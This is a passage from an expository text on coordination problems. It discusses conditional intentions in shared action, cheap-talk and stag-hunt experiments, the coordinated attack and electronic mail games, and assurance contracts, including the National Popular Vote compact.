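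The exchange about the walk then works as follows:

1. A says, "I'll go for a walk if you will." She thereby commits herself on condition that B commits himself in the same way. If B doesn't, A can stay at home and will still have spoken truly.
2. B says, "Then I will." His commitment is conditional on A's, and by saying "then" he shows that he takes A to have made hers.
3. B's answer satisfies A's condition, because people in conversation normally assume that they understand and believe each other. (Whether B's words deserve belief is a further question.)
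4. If either of them stayed at home now, that person would have spoken falsely, so both have an extra motive to go.

A's condition is that B commits to walking, not that he walks, so it can be met before anyone has moved, which removes the deadlock. This also explains why "Well, I will if you will" would be a slightly uncooperative reply. A has already committed herself as far as she can, and B is talking as if she had not.

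Velleman contrasts this exchange with one in which A says, "I'm going out for a walk," and B says, "I'm going out for a walk, too." There, each person settles only whether he or she will walk. In the conditional exchange, neither statement settles anything alone, but together they settle that both people will walk. A has given B a partial say over what A will do, and B has done the same for A.

The exchange also resolves the underdetermination once both people have spoken. "A acts if and only if B acts" is satisfied whether both act or neither does. Under Velleman's reading, each has to walk if both have committed themselves, so once they have, only walking together satisfies the commitments.

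In the stag hunt, A risks little by speaking first. If B agrees, she gets 4, and if he doesn't, she can still hunt hare for 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players need a stronger wish not to have spoken falsely. Each would gain 1 by defecting after the exchange, so that wish must be worth more than 1 to both of them.

### Roth's dilemma

Roth (2014) argues in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* that conditional intentions of this kind don't commit anyone to anything. His argument depends on where the "if" belongs.

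An intention is *externally conditional* when it exists only if the condition holds, as in "If you intend to walk, I intend to walk." It is *internally conditional* when the condition is part of what the person intends, as in "I intend to walk-if-you-intend-to." In the second example, the speaker already has an intention, even if the other person turns out to have none.

If both intentions are external, substituting one into the other leaves only the empty statement that A intends to walk if A intends to walk. Roth concludes that A has no intention at all. Adding that both people want a walk wouldn't help, because wanting to do something is not a commitment to do it.

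If both intentions are internal, this substitution no longer works, but Roth has two other objections. One is that the intentions are now too independent of each other. When people walk together, one normally wouldn't have an intention about the walk unless the other did too. Roth thinks this dependence is what made the conditional account attractive.

His other objection is that both people can drop out without fault. If A intends to go to the beach if it is sunny, she can't control the sun, so a sunny afternoon leaves her with only one way to live up to her intention. But suppose she intends to give B $1,000 unless she snaps her fingers in the next minute. She can escape paying by snapping her fingers, so it is difficult to see why she would form such an intention. Roth thinks that the walk resembles the second case:

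1. A's intention requires her to walk only if B keeps his matching intention.
2. B has no reason to keep his intention once he knows that A has dropped hers.
3. So if A openly drops her intention, B will drop his.
4. The condition on A's intention then no longer holds, and nothing requires her to walk.

It is usually irrational to drop an intention for no reason, since intentions are useful only if they are fairly stable. Roth argues that A is free to drop hers here because its condition has failed. But when A drops her intention, B still has his, so the condition still holds. It fails only afterwards, as a result of what she did, so its failure can't excuse her.

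### Activation and precaution

Rachar replies to Roth with the example of a nurse who intends to change a patient's drip if the patient is still alive tomorrow. The nurse can't carry out this intention by killing the patient. That would only make the intention *moot*, meaning no occasion to carry it out could arise. In ordinary logic, "if the patient is alive, the nurse changes the drip" counts as true when the patient is dead, but the nurse didn't intend to make the sentence true in this way.

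This example doesn't fully answer Roth, who claims only that A violates no requirement by dropping her intention, not that she carries it out by doing so. Rachar agrees with Roth about some conditional intentions, which he calls precautionary plans. Someone who intends to protest if there is another act of violence would much rather there were none, and she is free to try to prevent it. A, by contrast, hopes that B will be willing to walk. Rachar therefore requires the intentions behind joint action to be *non-precautionary*, meaning that each person also undertakes not to make the condition fail. They must also be internal, and they must be *reciprocal*, meaning that each person's condition is the other's matching intention.

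Rachar answers the complaint about independence by distinguishing an intention's existence from its *activation*. A conditional intention becomes active when its condition is met and the person who has the intention believes that it is met. Even before then, the intention places some demands on her. If A intends to walk with B at three o'clock provided he is willing, she shouldn't book a dental appointment for the same time. Rachar thinks it is enough that each intention is needed to activate the other, even if A's doesn't depend on B's for its existence.

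Rachar's answer depends heavily on the requirement that the intentions be non-precautionary, which he adds separately because the word "if" does not imply it. He suspects that people who aim to do something together usually have such an undertaking in the background. This is plausible in the stag hunt, where each hunter does better if the other is willing. It helps less in the prisoner's dilemma. A has every reason to keep B willing to cooperate, because she would do best if he cooperated and she did not. To explain why she would do her own part, Rachar has to rely on the general rule against dropping an intention without good reason, but A may think a higher payoff is a good reason.

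Rachar also changes what each person intends. Commodity traders respond to one another's trades and so produce a market price, but none of them need aim at that price. Price-fixers might make exactly the same trades as part of a plan to produce it. Unlike ordinary traders, they would watch whether the plan was working, help one another and bargain over how to proceed. To capture this difference, Rachar has each person intend "that we walk, if you intend likewise" and not merely "to walk". A's intention then can't succeed unless B has his. If she tried to trick him into coming, she would show that she intended the walk whether or not he was willing. His condition would no longer hold, and he would probably drop his intention.

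People can also have different reasons for including the condition. A person may intend to work at the library if it is open, because otherwise she can't work there. Or she may intend to work there if her neighbour is practising the drums, because otherwise she doesn't think it worthwhile. A stag hunter has the first kind of reason if she can't catch a stag alone. In the walk example, A has the second kind if she could walk alone but wants B's company. Rachar thinks standard cases of acting together involve the second kind, but he doesn't rule out the first.

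### What "likewise" leaves open

Even if conditional intentions are real commitments, two of them may be unable to satisfy each other's conditions. Suppose A intends to walk if B intends to walk, and B intends to walk if A intends to walk. Taken literally, A's condition requires B to have an unconditional intention to walk, but B has only a conditional one. B's condition fails for the same reason. Rachar credits Gilbert with raising this problem.

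Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem. Call a plain intention to walk a 0-intention. A 1-intention is an intention to walk if the other person has a 0-intention, a 2-intention is an intention to walk if the other person has a 1-intention, and so on. If both people have 1-intentions, each needs the other to have a 0-intention. If both have 2-intentions, each needs the other to have a 1-intention. Neither person's condition is met in either case, and the same is true at every higher level.

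They can succeed if A has a 2-intention and B has a 1-intention. B's intention then satisfies A's condition, A's active intention to walk satisfies B's, and both go. Rachar rejects this arrangement as not reciprocal because one person always has one condition fewer. In practice, A and B also have to coordinate on who will have which intention if neither speaks first.

The word "likewise" avoids the mismatch because each person then intends to walk if the other has the same kind of intention. But to describe A's intention, one has to say what would count as a similar intention in B, and that depends on what A's intention is, so the description never ends.

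Velleman notes that the same regress comes up in work on the prisoner's dilemma, where J. V. Howard and Peter Danielson proposed comparing the wording of the agents' intentions. Velleman rejects this solution because the same words can mean different things. His own answer is that two intentions can match in what they leave open as well as in what they specify. A's and B's intentions both specify a walk, and both leave open what a "like" intention would be. It is therefore definite that they match, so each satisfies the other's condition. Rachar compares this to a ratio, which can be fixed at one to two without fixing either number.

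Velleman (2013), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, adds an example from publishing. A British publisher used to sell books on condition that buyers not lend or resell them without its consent and "without a similar condition being imposed on the subsequent purchaser". A full statement of that condition would have to include the similar condition, which would include another, without end. Velleman remarks that this alarmed nobody, and he thinks people can have attitudes whose content can't be completed, so long as part of it is complete.

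Roth is less optimistic and reports that the philosopher Kit Fine has expressed doubts too. The publisher's notice is weaker support than it seems. It forbids every buyer to resell the book without consent, and this ban holds whatever one makes of the rest of the notice. A's intention has no such independent part, because she has to walk only if B's intention is like hers. A closer parallel would be two buyers who each owe the publisher nothing unless the other has signed a similar contract.

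Velleman's answer is plausible even without the notice. A's and B's intentions concern the same walk, and each refers to the other in the same way, so it is hard to see what could make them unlike. In the original problem, the two agents could either act or not act, and their conditions did not determine which they would do. Likeness doesn't have this problem, because two intentions that share all their relevant features are alike. A sceptic could reply that two people who each say "I think whatever he thinks" match perfectly, though neither has an opinion. But A and B have at least mentioned a walk, and they need only recognise that their intentions have the same form. Rachar similarly says that each person need only be satisfied that the other's intention mirrors their own.

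The answer works less well when the other person is more willing than A requires. Suppose B will go for a walk whatever A does. His intention is unconditional, so it isn't like A's, and on a strict reading A stays at home even though B is certain to go. Rachar accepts something like this for shared activity, because someone who would go ahead regardless isn't responding to his partner. But a hunter who needs help with a stag would be foolish to refuse a partner who is certain to help.

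A could instead intend to walk if B's intention, given hers, would lead him to walk. B meets this looser condition even if he will walk whatever happens. But if B's intention has the same looser condition, whether each intention leads to walking depends on whether the other does. The intentions are then consistent both with A and B walking and with neither walking, so the outcome is underdetermined again. Comparing the form of the intentions rather than their results avoids this underdetermination but excludes some willing partners.

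The participants also have to know that their intentions match. Rachar assumes that they have common knowledge of each other's intentions. Velleman's walkers learn of them by talking, and he notes that A's full commitment is to walk if B is willing *and she recognises that he is*. Two hunters who can't communicate may both have the right intention and still hunt hare, because neither has grounds to think that the other has it. The account explains what they would need to know about each other, but it doesn't stop the regress of expectations they would have to work through to find out.

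### Bratman's interdependent intentions

Bratman keeps intentions of the form "I intend that we do this", which Velleman had thought would leave the other person nothing to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Bratman's theory, two people who share an intention to paint a house each intend that they paint it. Each also intends to act because of both their intentions and in accordance with them, and intends that their more detailed plans fit together. It isn't enough that both intend to paint the house if A plans to paint it all green and B plans to paint it all purple.

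Bratman thinks that A can intend something that isn't entirely up to her if she can reasonably predict that B will do his part, just as a person can intend to work on her tan at the beach this afternoon if she can reasonably predict sunshine. Velleman now accepts that Bratman has refuted his original objection. If each person's "we" intention is conditional on the other's, each person settles only what is up to them. Velleman considers this solution consistent with his own.

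The encyclopedia objects to a more modest theory in which each person intends only to do his own part. If B's part is to walk at a certain pace, he could intend to do that while also intending to trip A. If his part is "my share of our walking together", the theory assumes the idea of acting together that it was supposed to explain.

Roth argues that someone who is deciding what to do can't also treat her choice as an event to predict. Conditional cooperators face this problem. If B will walk only if A does, A can't predict whether B will walk without predicting her own decision, which she hasn't yet made. She doesn't have this problem if she plans to go to the beach if it's sunny, because the weather doesn't depend on whether she goes.

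Bratman could reply that A only needs to predict that B will join her *if* she decides to walk, which she can do without predicting her own decision. This is a good reply when B can see or hear what she has decided. If both have to choose at the same moment, each may correctly believe that the other would join after learning of a decision to walk, but neither will learn of one in time.

Roth suggests that A may sometimes act directly on B's intention without predicting what B will do. On this view, B can have the authority to settle what A is to do, and A can be entitled to rely on B's judgment. The encyclopedia compares this to a command in some respects. A can proceed this way only after B has made up his mind.

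### What the partners owe each other

Gilbert has since disavowed the conditional account that Velleman attributed to her. Rachar quotes her later view that such accounts can probably be ruled out in advance, because it is "hard to see" how conditional personal commitments could make people answerable to one another. She thinks acting together does make them answerable. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him because they are walking together.

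Roth made the same objection in 2004. A person who intends to go cycling if it is sunny doesn't owe it to the weather to go. Making the intention conditional on what other people do doesn't seem to change this. A driver who intends to use the surface streets if many others take the freeway doesn't owe it to the people on the freeway to do so.

Gilbert's alternative is a *joint commitment*. People create it by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together, and they can end it only if they all agree. A therefore can't cancel it just by changing her mind, as she could with a personal intention. This removes the easy exit in Roth's dilemma, although many philosophers think the rule against withdrawing alone is too strict.

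Bratman thinks acting together usually creates obligations, because people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created in others. But he denies that it always does. If two men are raiding a village and one is too lazy to look for loot, his partner has no right to complain, since neither should be raiding the village. Gilbert replies that the lazy raider does have an obligation to his partner, though not one of the familiar moral kind. She even thinks such obligations exist when one person has coerced the other into taking part.

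Rachar tries to answer the objection without appealing to joint commitments. The driver's plans depend on what other people do, but not on whether those people's plans depend on his. A and B, however, have each made their intention conditional on the other's being conditional in return. When A satisfies B's condition, she changes what he is rationally required to do, and he does the same for her. Rachar thinks this dependence could be the basis of an obligation, but he doesn't say which moral principle would turn it into one. He claims only that Gilbert and Roth can't dismiss the conditional account from the start.

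In the stag hunt, A and B don't need obligations, because each does best by hunting stag once sure that the other will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alan would be better off staying at home after Fiona has helped him. If he owes her his help and cares enough about that obligation, she has a reason to go first that his conditional intention alone might not give her.

But joint commitments have to start somehow, which raises the original problem again. The encyclopedia points out that even if everyone expresses readiness to act together, it doesn't follow that they have all committed themselves. Critics have also called the account circular, because expressing readiness to each other looks like something people do together and so would already require a joint commitment. Velleman considered a similar charge against his own theory and answered that A needs only the private aim of beginning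 a statement that B can finish. Gilbert could give the same reply, but she would still have to explain what B's answer does. If "I'm ready if you are" already commits the speaker conditionally, as Velleman thought, then a matching answer from B commits them both. If it expresses only a willingness to become committed, A and B can both say it and still be waiting for someone to commit.

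## What messages and promises can settle

Velleman's walkers set off because each takes the other at their word. A self-interested listener has to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing whatever they planned to do. Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, it doesn't bind the sender and the listener can't check it. "I will if you will" is usually cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can be useful even though lying carries no penalty, but that players who can talk won't always reach the best equilibrium.

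### When a listener should believe a message

In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan and Roberto leave the same car park in separate cars, hoping to eat together. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Eating together is worth 3 to each of them at a good restaurant and 1 at the station, and neither gains anything from eating alone. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2."

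Her message is *self-signalling*, meaning she wants Roberto to believe it if and only if it is true. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to Eatery 2. The message is also *self-committing*, meaning she has reason to do as she said if she thinks he believes her. Roberto can therefore follow her with some confidence. They also do better than they would by relying on a focal point such as the station, which might be the obvious place to meet but has the worst food.

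Even here, Roberto can rationally ignore Susan. If he ignores whatever she says, she may as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense, he is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin think this equilibrium is absurd for people who share a language. Such people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead them. On this view, a message works rather like one of Schelling's clues, because it picks out one equilibrium for people who read it the same way.

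Talk helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Susan and Roberto are working on a joint project worth 7 to each if both work hard and 6 to each if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan promises to work hard. She would like Roberto to believe her whether or not she plans to keep her promise, and she does better by slacking even if he believes her. Roberto also does better by slacking, so her promise gives him no reason to work even if he trusts her completely.

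### Aumann's stag hunt

The economist Robert Aumann described a harder case in 1990. In Farrell and Rabin's telling, Artemis and Calliope each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the rabbit hunter, who has all the rabbits to herself, gets 8. Each should hunt stag only if she is more than 7/8 sure that the other will.

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a player who hunts rabbits gets 3 whatever her partner does, so she has no reason to mislead him. In Aumann's game, she gets 8 if her partner hunts stag and 7 if he hunts rabbits. Artemis would therefore like Calliope to believe "I'll hunt stag" even if Artemis means to hunt rabbits. The message is self-committing but not self-signalling. Aumann concluded that neither player learns anything about what the other will do from an agreement to hunt stag. "I will if you will" has the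 same problem, since a player who means to hunt rabbits would also want to say it.

Artemis might urge Calliope to hunt stag and then hunt rabbits herself, even though hunting stag together would give her 9, because she may expect her words to have only a modest effect. Suppose she thinks Calliope is 50 per cent likely to hunt stag if Artemis says nothing and 75 per cent likely if Artemis promises to hunt stag too. After promising, Artemis can expect 6.75 from stag and 7.75 from rabbits, so she breaks her promise. She would keep it only if she thought it had made Calliope more than 7/8 likely to hunt stag. Whether Artemis keeps her word depends on how far she expects Calliope to trust it, and how far Calliope should trust it depends on whether Artemis will keep it, which is the same regress of expectations, now about trust.

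Joseph Farrell replied in 1988, before Aumann's paper appeared, that the argument depends on when Artemis decides what to hunt. If she has already decided to hunt rabbits, she will still say "stag", and Aumann is right. But if she speaks before deciding, she may reason that Calliope will believe her, so she should hunt stag herself.

Schlag and Vida (2013) formalize this reply in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*. When Artemis speaks before choosing, both of her possible messages can be true and believed. She gets 9 if Calliope believes "stag" and both hunt stag, but only 7 if Calliope believes "rabbits" and both hunt rabbits, so she says "stag" and means it. But when she speaks after secretly choosing rabbits, she gets 8 from a believed lie and 7 from the truth. Calliope then can't believe everything Artemis might say, so talk is useless.

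The model assumes that listeners believe messages whenever they consistently can. This assumption rules out babbling from the start, so the model supports Farrell only if Calliope is that kind of listener and Artemis knows it. Harsanyi found Aumann's argument more convincing, and it led him to give up payoff dominance.

### Messages in the laboratory

Three experiments tested whether people act on such messages. In each, participants played many rounds with changing, anonymous partners. A one-way message came from one member of the pair, while two-way messages came from both at once.

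*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compares one-way and two-way messages. In its stag hunt, safe play always paid 800, so Aumann's argument did not apply. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a repeat of this game in Manchester and a second game with Aumann's incentives. Before choosing, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer.

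In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play with one-way messages on paper. He ran three versions of the game, which differed in what a player got for acting alone. He also tested Farrell's point about timing by having some senders record their choice before they wrote their message. The table gives the share of pairs in which both players took the joint action. The figures for Cooper and colleagues cover the last 11 of 22 rounds.

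| Experiment | Payoffs: both act; act alone; safe while other acts; both safe | Messages | Both acted, no messages | Both acted, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 1000; 0; 800; 800 | one-way | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 1000; 0; 800; 800 | two-way | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | 1000; 0; 800; 800 | two-way | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | 1000; 0; 900; 700 | two-way | 5.5% | 18.5% |
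| Charness | 90; 50, 10 or 0; 80; 70 | one-way, before choosing | 16% | 86% |
| Charness | 90; 10; 80; 70 | one-way, after choosing | 13% | 38% |
| Charness | 1000; 0; 800; 800 | one-way, before choosing | not tested | 72% |
| Charness | 1000; 0; 900; 700 | one-way, before choosing | not tested | 84% |

The Manchester results favour Aumann. When safe play always paid 800, pairs agreed on the joint action 148 times and carried it out 137 times. With Aumann's incentives, they agreed 130 times and carried it out only 32 times. Players announced the joint action about equally often in both games, but kept to it much less often with Aumann's incentives. In that game, talk even raised the share of mismatched pairs from 27 to 47 per cent. Given how others behaved, a player's best policy was to announce the joint action and then play safe.

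In Barcelona, by contrast, messages worked very well. Senders announced the joint action 95 per cent of the time, and after such a message both senders and receivers took it about 94 per cent of the time. That is above even the 7/8 threshold, so the receivers were right to trust the senders. Charness got 84 per cent with the same payoffs that had produced 18.5 per cent in Manchester, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference. He suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that writing may be more credible than a computer message, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other.

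Charness's repetitions of the other experiments also support Aumann's prediction about what a player who intends to play safe will say. When safe play always paid 800, 20 of the 23 senders who played safe had said they would. With Aumann's incentives, all 13 senders who played safe had announced the joint action. But Aumann's argument doesn't predict how many players will intend to play safe, and since 107 of the 120 senders did what they had announced, the message was still good evidence of what a sender would do.

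Whether senders chose their action before or after writing their message also made a large difference. When they chose first, two of the six groups took the joint action almost all the time, two soon settled on safe play and two remained mixed. On the most cautious statistical test, these results differed significantly from those when the message came first, as Farrell's reply would suggest, but with so few groups the test could not separate them from the results without messages.

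Charness also had students play a prisoner's dilemma, partly to check whether they felt bound by what they had written. They promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept about one promise in ten. Both players cooperated in only 2 of the 90 pairs. Richer conversation may work better. Charness cites an experiment by Robyn Dawes and co-workers in which talking in person substantially increased cooperation in a similar dilemma. Farrell and Rabin think many people who play such games for moderate stakes want to cooperate if the other player does. These people are in a stag hunt, where a promise can assure them that the other player will cooperate.

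### The coordinated attack

The players in these experiments could rely on their messages arriving. Computer scientists use the *coordinated attack problem* to study communication when messages may go missing. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of a valley held by an enemy. They will win if both attack at dawn, but the enemy will destroy an army that attacks alone, so neither will attack without being certain that the other will. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch in the valley.

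General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so B can't count on A to attack. B sends back a confirmation. If it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B can't tell whether it arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of deliveries can produce it.

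No better set of rules can help the generals. Suppose some rules let them attack after exchanging messages and guarantee that neither attacks alone. Among the cases in which they attack, at least one has the fewest delivered messages.

1. The general who sent the last message to arrive attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
2. He would therefore attack even if the enemy had caught that messenger.
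3. Since the rules never let one general attack alone, the other would attack as well.
4. They would then both attack after one delivery fewer, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number.

If the generals ever attack, the smallest number of delivered messages at which they attack must be zero, so they sometimes attack even though no message has arrived. Generals who won't attack without a message will therefore never attack, however many messages they exchange.

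### The electronic mail game

A stag hunter doesn't need to be certain of her partner, only 75 per cent sure. Even so, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in his electronic mail game of 1989 that a reliable messenger may not be enough.

*Rubinstein's Proof*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the game's two players Lizzi and Joanna. The reasoning is easiest to follow with the familiar stag hunt payoffs of 4 each for catching a stag together, 0 for hunting one in vain and 3 for hunting hare. There is a stag in the forest with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi can see whether it is there. If it is, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each player then sees how many messages her own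 computer has sent and chooses whether to hunt stag or hare.

1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, there is no stag, so she hunts hare.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either there is no stag (probability 0.51) or there is one and Lizzi's message went missing (probability 0.49ε). The first is far more likely, so Joanna hunts hare.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message went missing, with probability ε, or it arrived and Joanna's reply went missing, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own message went missing is therefore ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε), or 1 / (2 − ε), which is more than 1/2. In that case Joanna hunts hare, by step 2. Stag is worth less than 2 to Lizzi, so she hunts hare, although she knows there is a stag.
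4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message and received no further reply, the same calculation applies. It is more likely than not that her confirmation went missing, in which case Lizzi hunts hare, by step 3. So Joanna hunts hare too.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. If one message in a hundred goes missing, the computers will send 100 on average before they stop, and Lizzi and Joanna will still hunt hare. The probability in step 3 is just above one half (50.25 per cent if ε is 1 per cent) because a reply can go missing only if the original message arrived. A player who is only about 50 per cent sure of her partner is well short of the 75 per cent she needs to hunt stag.

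As in the global games of van Damme and Carlsson, the reasoning starts from a case in which hare is clearly best and extends to cases in which it isn't clearly best. The reasoning also depends on how risky the joint action is. If the threshold were 1/3, as in Hi-Lo, instead of 3/4, Lizzi should go ahead when she is 49.75 per cent sure that Joanna got her message and will act on it.

### Enough confidence at every level

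Lizzi and Joanna's trouble comes partly from their confirmations, and they would do better with less information about what the other knows. Suppose Lizzi sends a single message, which has a 99 per cent chance of arriving, and Joanna's computer never replies. If Joanna will hunt stag when she receives the message, hunting stag is worth 3.96 to Lizzi on average, so Lizzi should hunt stag. Joanna knows that Lizzi sends a message only when there is a stag, so she should hunt stag when the message arrives.

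A mediator can have the same effect. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) considers a version in which a mediator informs both players symmetrically. The players can coordinate on the risky but more rewarding action if messages are lost rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs. Suppose the mediator sees a stag and sends each player a message, and each message is independently lost with probability ε. A player who receives hers knows that her partner has received his with probability 1 − ε. If both hunt stag only when they receive a message, stag is worth 4(1 − ε) to her, which is more than 3 when ε is below 1/4.

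These players know less than Lizzi and Joanna do after a hundred messages, since neither knows that the other has heard about the stag. But if ε is 1 per cent and both messages arrive, each player is 99 per cent sure that both did, 99 per cent sure that the other is 99 per cent sure of it, and so on. Game theorists call this *common p-belief*, with p equal to 0.99. It approximates common knowledge but leaves a little doubt at every level. Lizzi and Joanna are certain at many levels, but at the next one the odds are nearly even, and in a stag hunt the doubt at that level can be enough to keep both from hunting the stag.

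A public announcement avoids the chain of confirmations. Everyone at the barbecue hears the cook and sees the others hearing him, so nobody has to confirm that they heard. But it matters that everybody is there. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two whose members meet in public but never all at once.

Real people may also reason less thoroughly than Rubinstein's players. If Lizzi thinks that Joanna, like most people, would hunt the stag after receiving five confirmations, then Lizzi should hunt it after receiving fifty. She would be relying on a prediction about Joanna's habits, which fails if Joanna is known to reason as strictly as the proof requires.

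None of these arrangements guarantees that anyone will hunt stag. With a single message, a mediator or a public announcement, it is still an equilibrium for both players to hunt hare whatever they hear. Each player has learned that there is a stag and that the other knows it, but still needs a reason to expect the other to hunt it.

### Moving first

An action can give a better reason to cooperate than a message can. If Calliope sees Artemis set off after the stag and knows that Artemis can't turn back, Calliope does best to follow, because she gets 9 rather than 8. She doesn't have to trust Artemis or work out what Artemis expects of her.

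Artemis still has to predict what Calliope will do, but this is simpler than before. If she starts with rabbits, Calliope will do the same and both will get 7. If she starts with the stag, she will get 9 if Calliope follows and 0 otherwise, so she should hunt it if she is more than 7/9 sure that Calliope will follow. That isn't much lower than the 7/8 she needed when they chose at the same time, but it is far easier to reach, because she only has to believe that Calliope can see her and prefers 9 to 8. She no longer has to work out what Calliope expects her to do.

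The other player has to see the first move. Some of Charness's senders chose before writing their messages, but their partners saw only a claim about the choice, which was no more reliable than other cheap talk. Someone must also be willing to move first. Artemis takes some risk by leading and Calliope takes none by following, so both may prefer to wait. But only one of them has to move first, and it does no harm if both move at once.

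In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a visible and final move may not help, as Fiona found with Alan's harvest. Susan is in the same position if she has to start work on the joint project before Roberto. He can promise to match her effort, but he would give up 1 by keeping that promise. Before Susan relies on it, she needs to know that he would lose more by breaking it.

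## Binding conditional pledges

A contract could give Roberto a reason to keep his promise. Suppose he and Susan each agree to work hard if the other has signed too, and a court fines anyone who signs and then slacks. If the fine is larger than the gain from slacking, Susan doesn't have to trust him, and neither of them has to start work first.

An enforcer who collects several conditional offers needs a rule for deciding which of them to put into effect, because even enforceable offers can be consistent with more than one outcome.

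### The largest consistent group

Four people are deciding whether to act. A and B will each act if at least one other person does, C will act if at least two others do, and D will act only if four others do. There are only three others besides D, so D's condition can never be met.

If nobody is acting, no condition is met and nobody starts. If all four start out acting, each sees three others acting, which is enough for A, B and C but not for D, who drops out. A, B and C then each see two others acting, which is still enough for them, so they continue. The same conditions can therefore lead to inaction or to joint action by three people, depending on how many are acting at the start.

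A rule can remove this underdetermination by starting with everybody, crossing off anyone whose condition fails, and rechecking the rest until nobody else drops out. This leaves the largest group whose members' conditions all hold. There is only one such group, because extra participants never violate an "at least" condition, so combining two consistent groups produces another consistent group. A and B could also act without C, but the rule selects the larger group.

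A could also act unconditionally, and B would follow, then C. The rule avoids the risk of moving first because it commits nobody until all the offers have been submitted.

In the stag hunt, this protection makes a conditional pledge safe. A hunter who pledges to hunt stag if her partner will gets 4 if he makes the same pledge and 3 if he refuses. If she refuses, she gets 3 either way. Without the rule, she had to be 75 per cent sure that he would hunt stag before doing so herself, but now any chance that he will pledge is enough reason for her to pledge.

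The prisoner's dilemma is nearly as easy. If Alan makes a conditional pledge, Fiona gets 3 by pledging too and 1 by refusing. If he refuses, she gets 1 either way. She would do better to refuse only if he pledged to cooperate unconditionally, and he has no reason to do that, since a conditional pledge never leaves him worse off. Both refusing is still an equilibrium, because a player who makes a conditional pledge alone gets 1, the same as by refusing.

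### Threshold contracts

Under an *assurance contract*, a project goes ahead only if enough people sign up, and the threshold is the same for everybody. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The dike is a *public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. A person who helps gets 900 if the others help too and loses 100 if they don't. A person who stays at home gets 950 if the others build the dike and 0 if they don't.

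These payoffs combine the doubt of the stag hunt with the temptation of the prisoner's dilemma. In Tabarrok's story, the mayor first announces that work will begin only if enough people come to the town hall. This prevents people from wasting effort on a dike that too few will help build, but anyone who expects the others to finish it still does better by staying at home (950) than by helping (900). So the mayor says that work will begin only if *everyone* agrees. Staying at home now guarantees a flood, so helping is the best reply if everyone else helps.

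But nobody agreeing is also an equilibrium. If walking to the town hall takes even a little trouble, a person who expects somebody to refuse will stay at home, and if enough people think this way they will turn out to be right. However, it can take more doubt than before to stop them. In the stag hunt, if making a pledge lowers a hunter's payoff by 0.1 and she gains 1 when her partner also pledges, she needs to be only 10 per cent sure that he will.

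Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* removes the remaining doubt by paying people who sign if the project fails. Suppose the mayor promises that if anybody refuses, everyone who agreed will get 50. A person who agrees then gets 900 if everyone else agrees and 50 if not, while a person who refuses gets 0. Agreeing is better whatever the others do, so nobody has to guess what they will do. If everyone sees this, they all agree and the mayor pays nothing.

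In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur makes the offer for profit. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which each person pays $80 for a public good worth $100 to them, gaining $20 if the contract succeeds. This works neatly only when the contract needs everyone. If it needs eight people out of ten, someone who expects eight others to sign would rather refuse, because she would get the $100 benefit without paying. Tabarrok shows that exactly eight people sign in every equilibrium where nobody randomises, so the project goes ahead. But there are 45 possible groups of eight, and everyone would prefer to be one of the two who don't pay, so the ten people have a new coordination problem over who will pay.

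The entrepreneur also has to know what the good is worth to people. If their valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the good costs nothing to produce, Tabarrok finds that the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only half the time. When it fails, the entrepreneur has to pay the bonuses. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who all value the good above some minimum. But Cato Unbound cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which the contracts increased the provision of public goods.

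### A threshold written into law

Some American states have passed a threshold contract as legislation. States award the 538 electoral votes that decide the presidency, and a candidate can win a majority of them while losing the nationwide popular vote. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact agree to award their electoral votes to the winner of that popular vote. National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes* (2016), a campaign page last updated in June 2026, says that the compact takes effect once states with 270 electoral votes have enacted it.

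As with Gold and Sugden's treaty, a state that joins early doesn't have to act until enough others have joined. The threshold is well chosen because 270 electoral votes are a majority, so once the compact is in force, its members can decide the election whatever the other states do.

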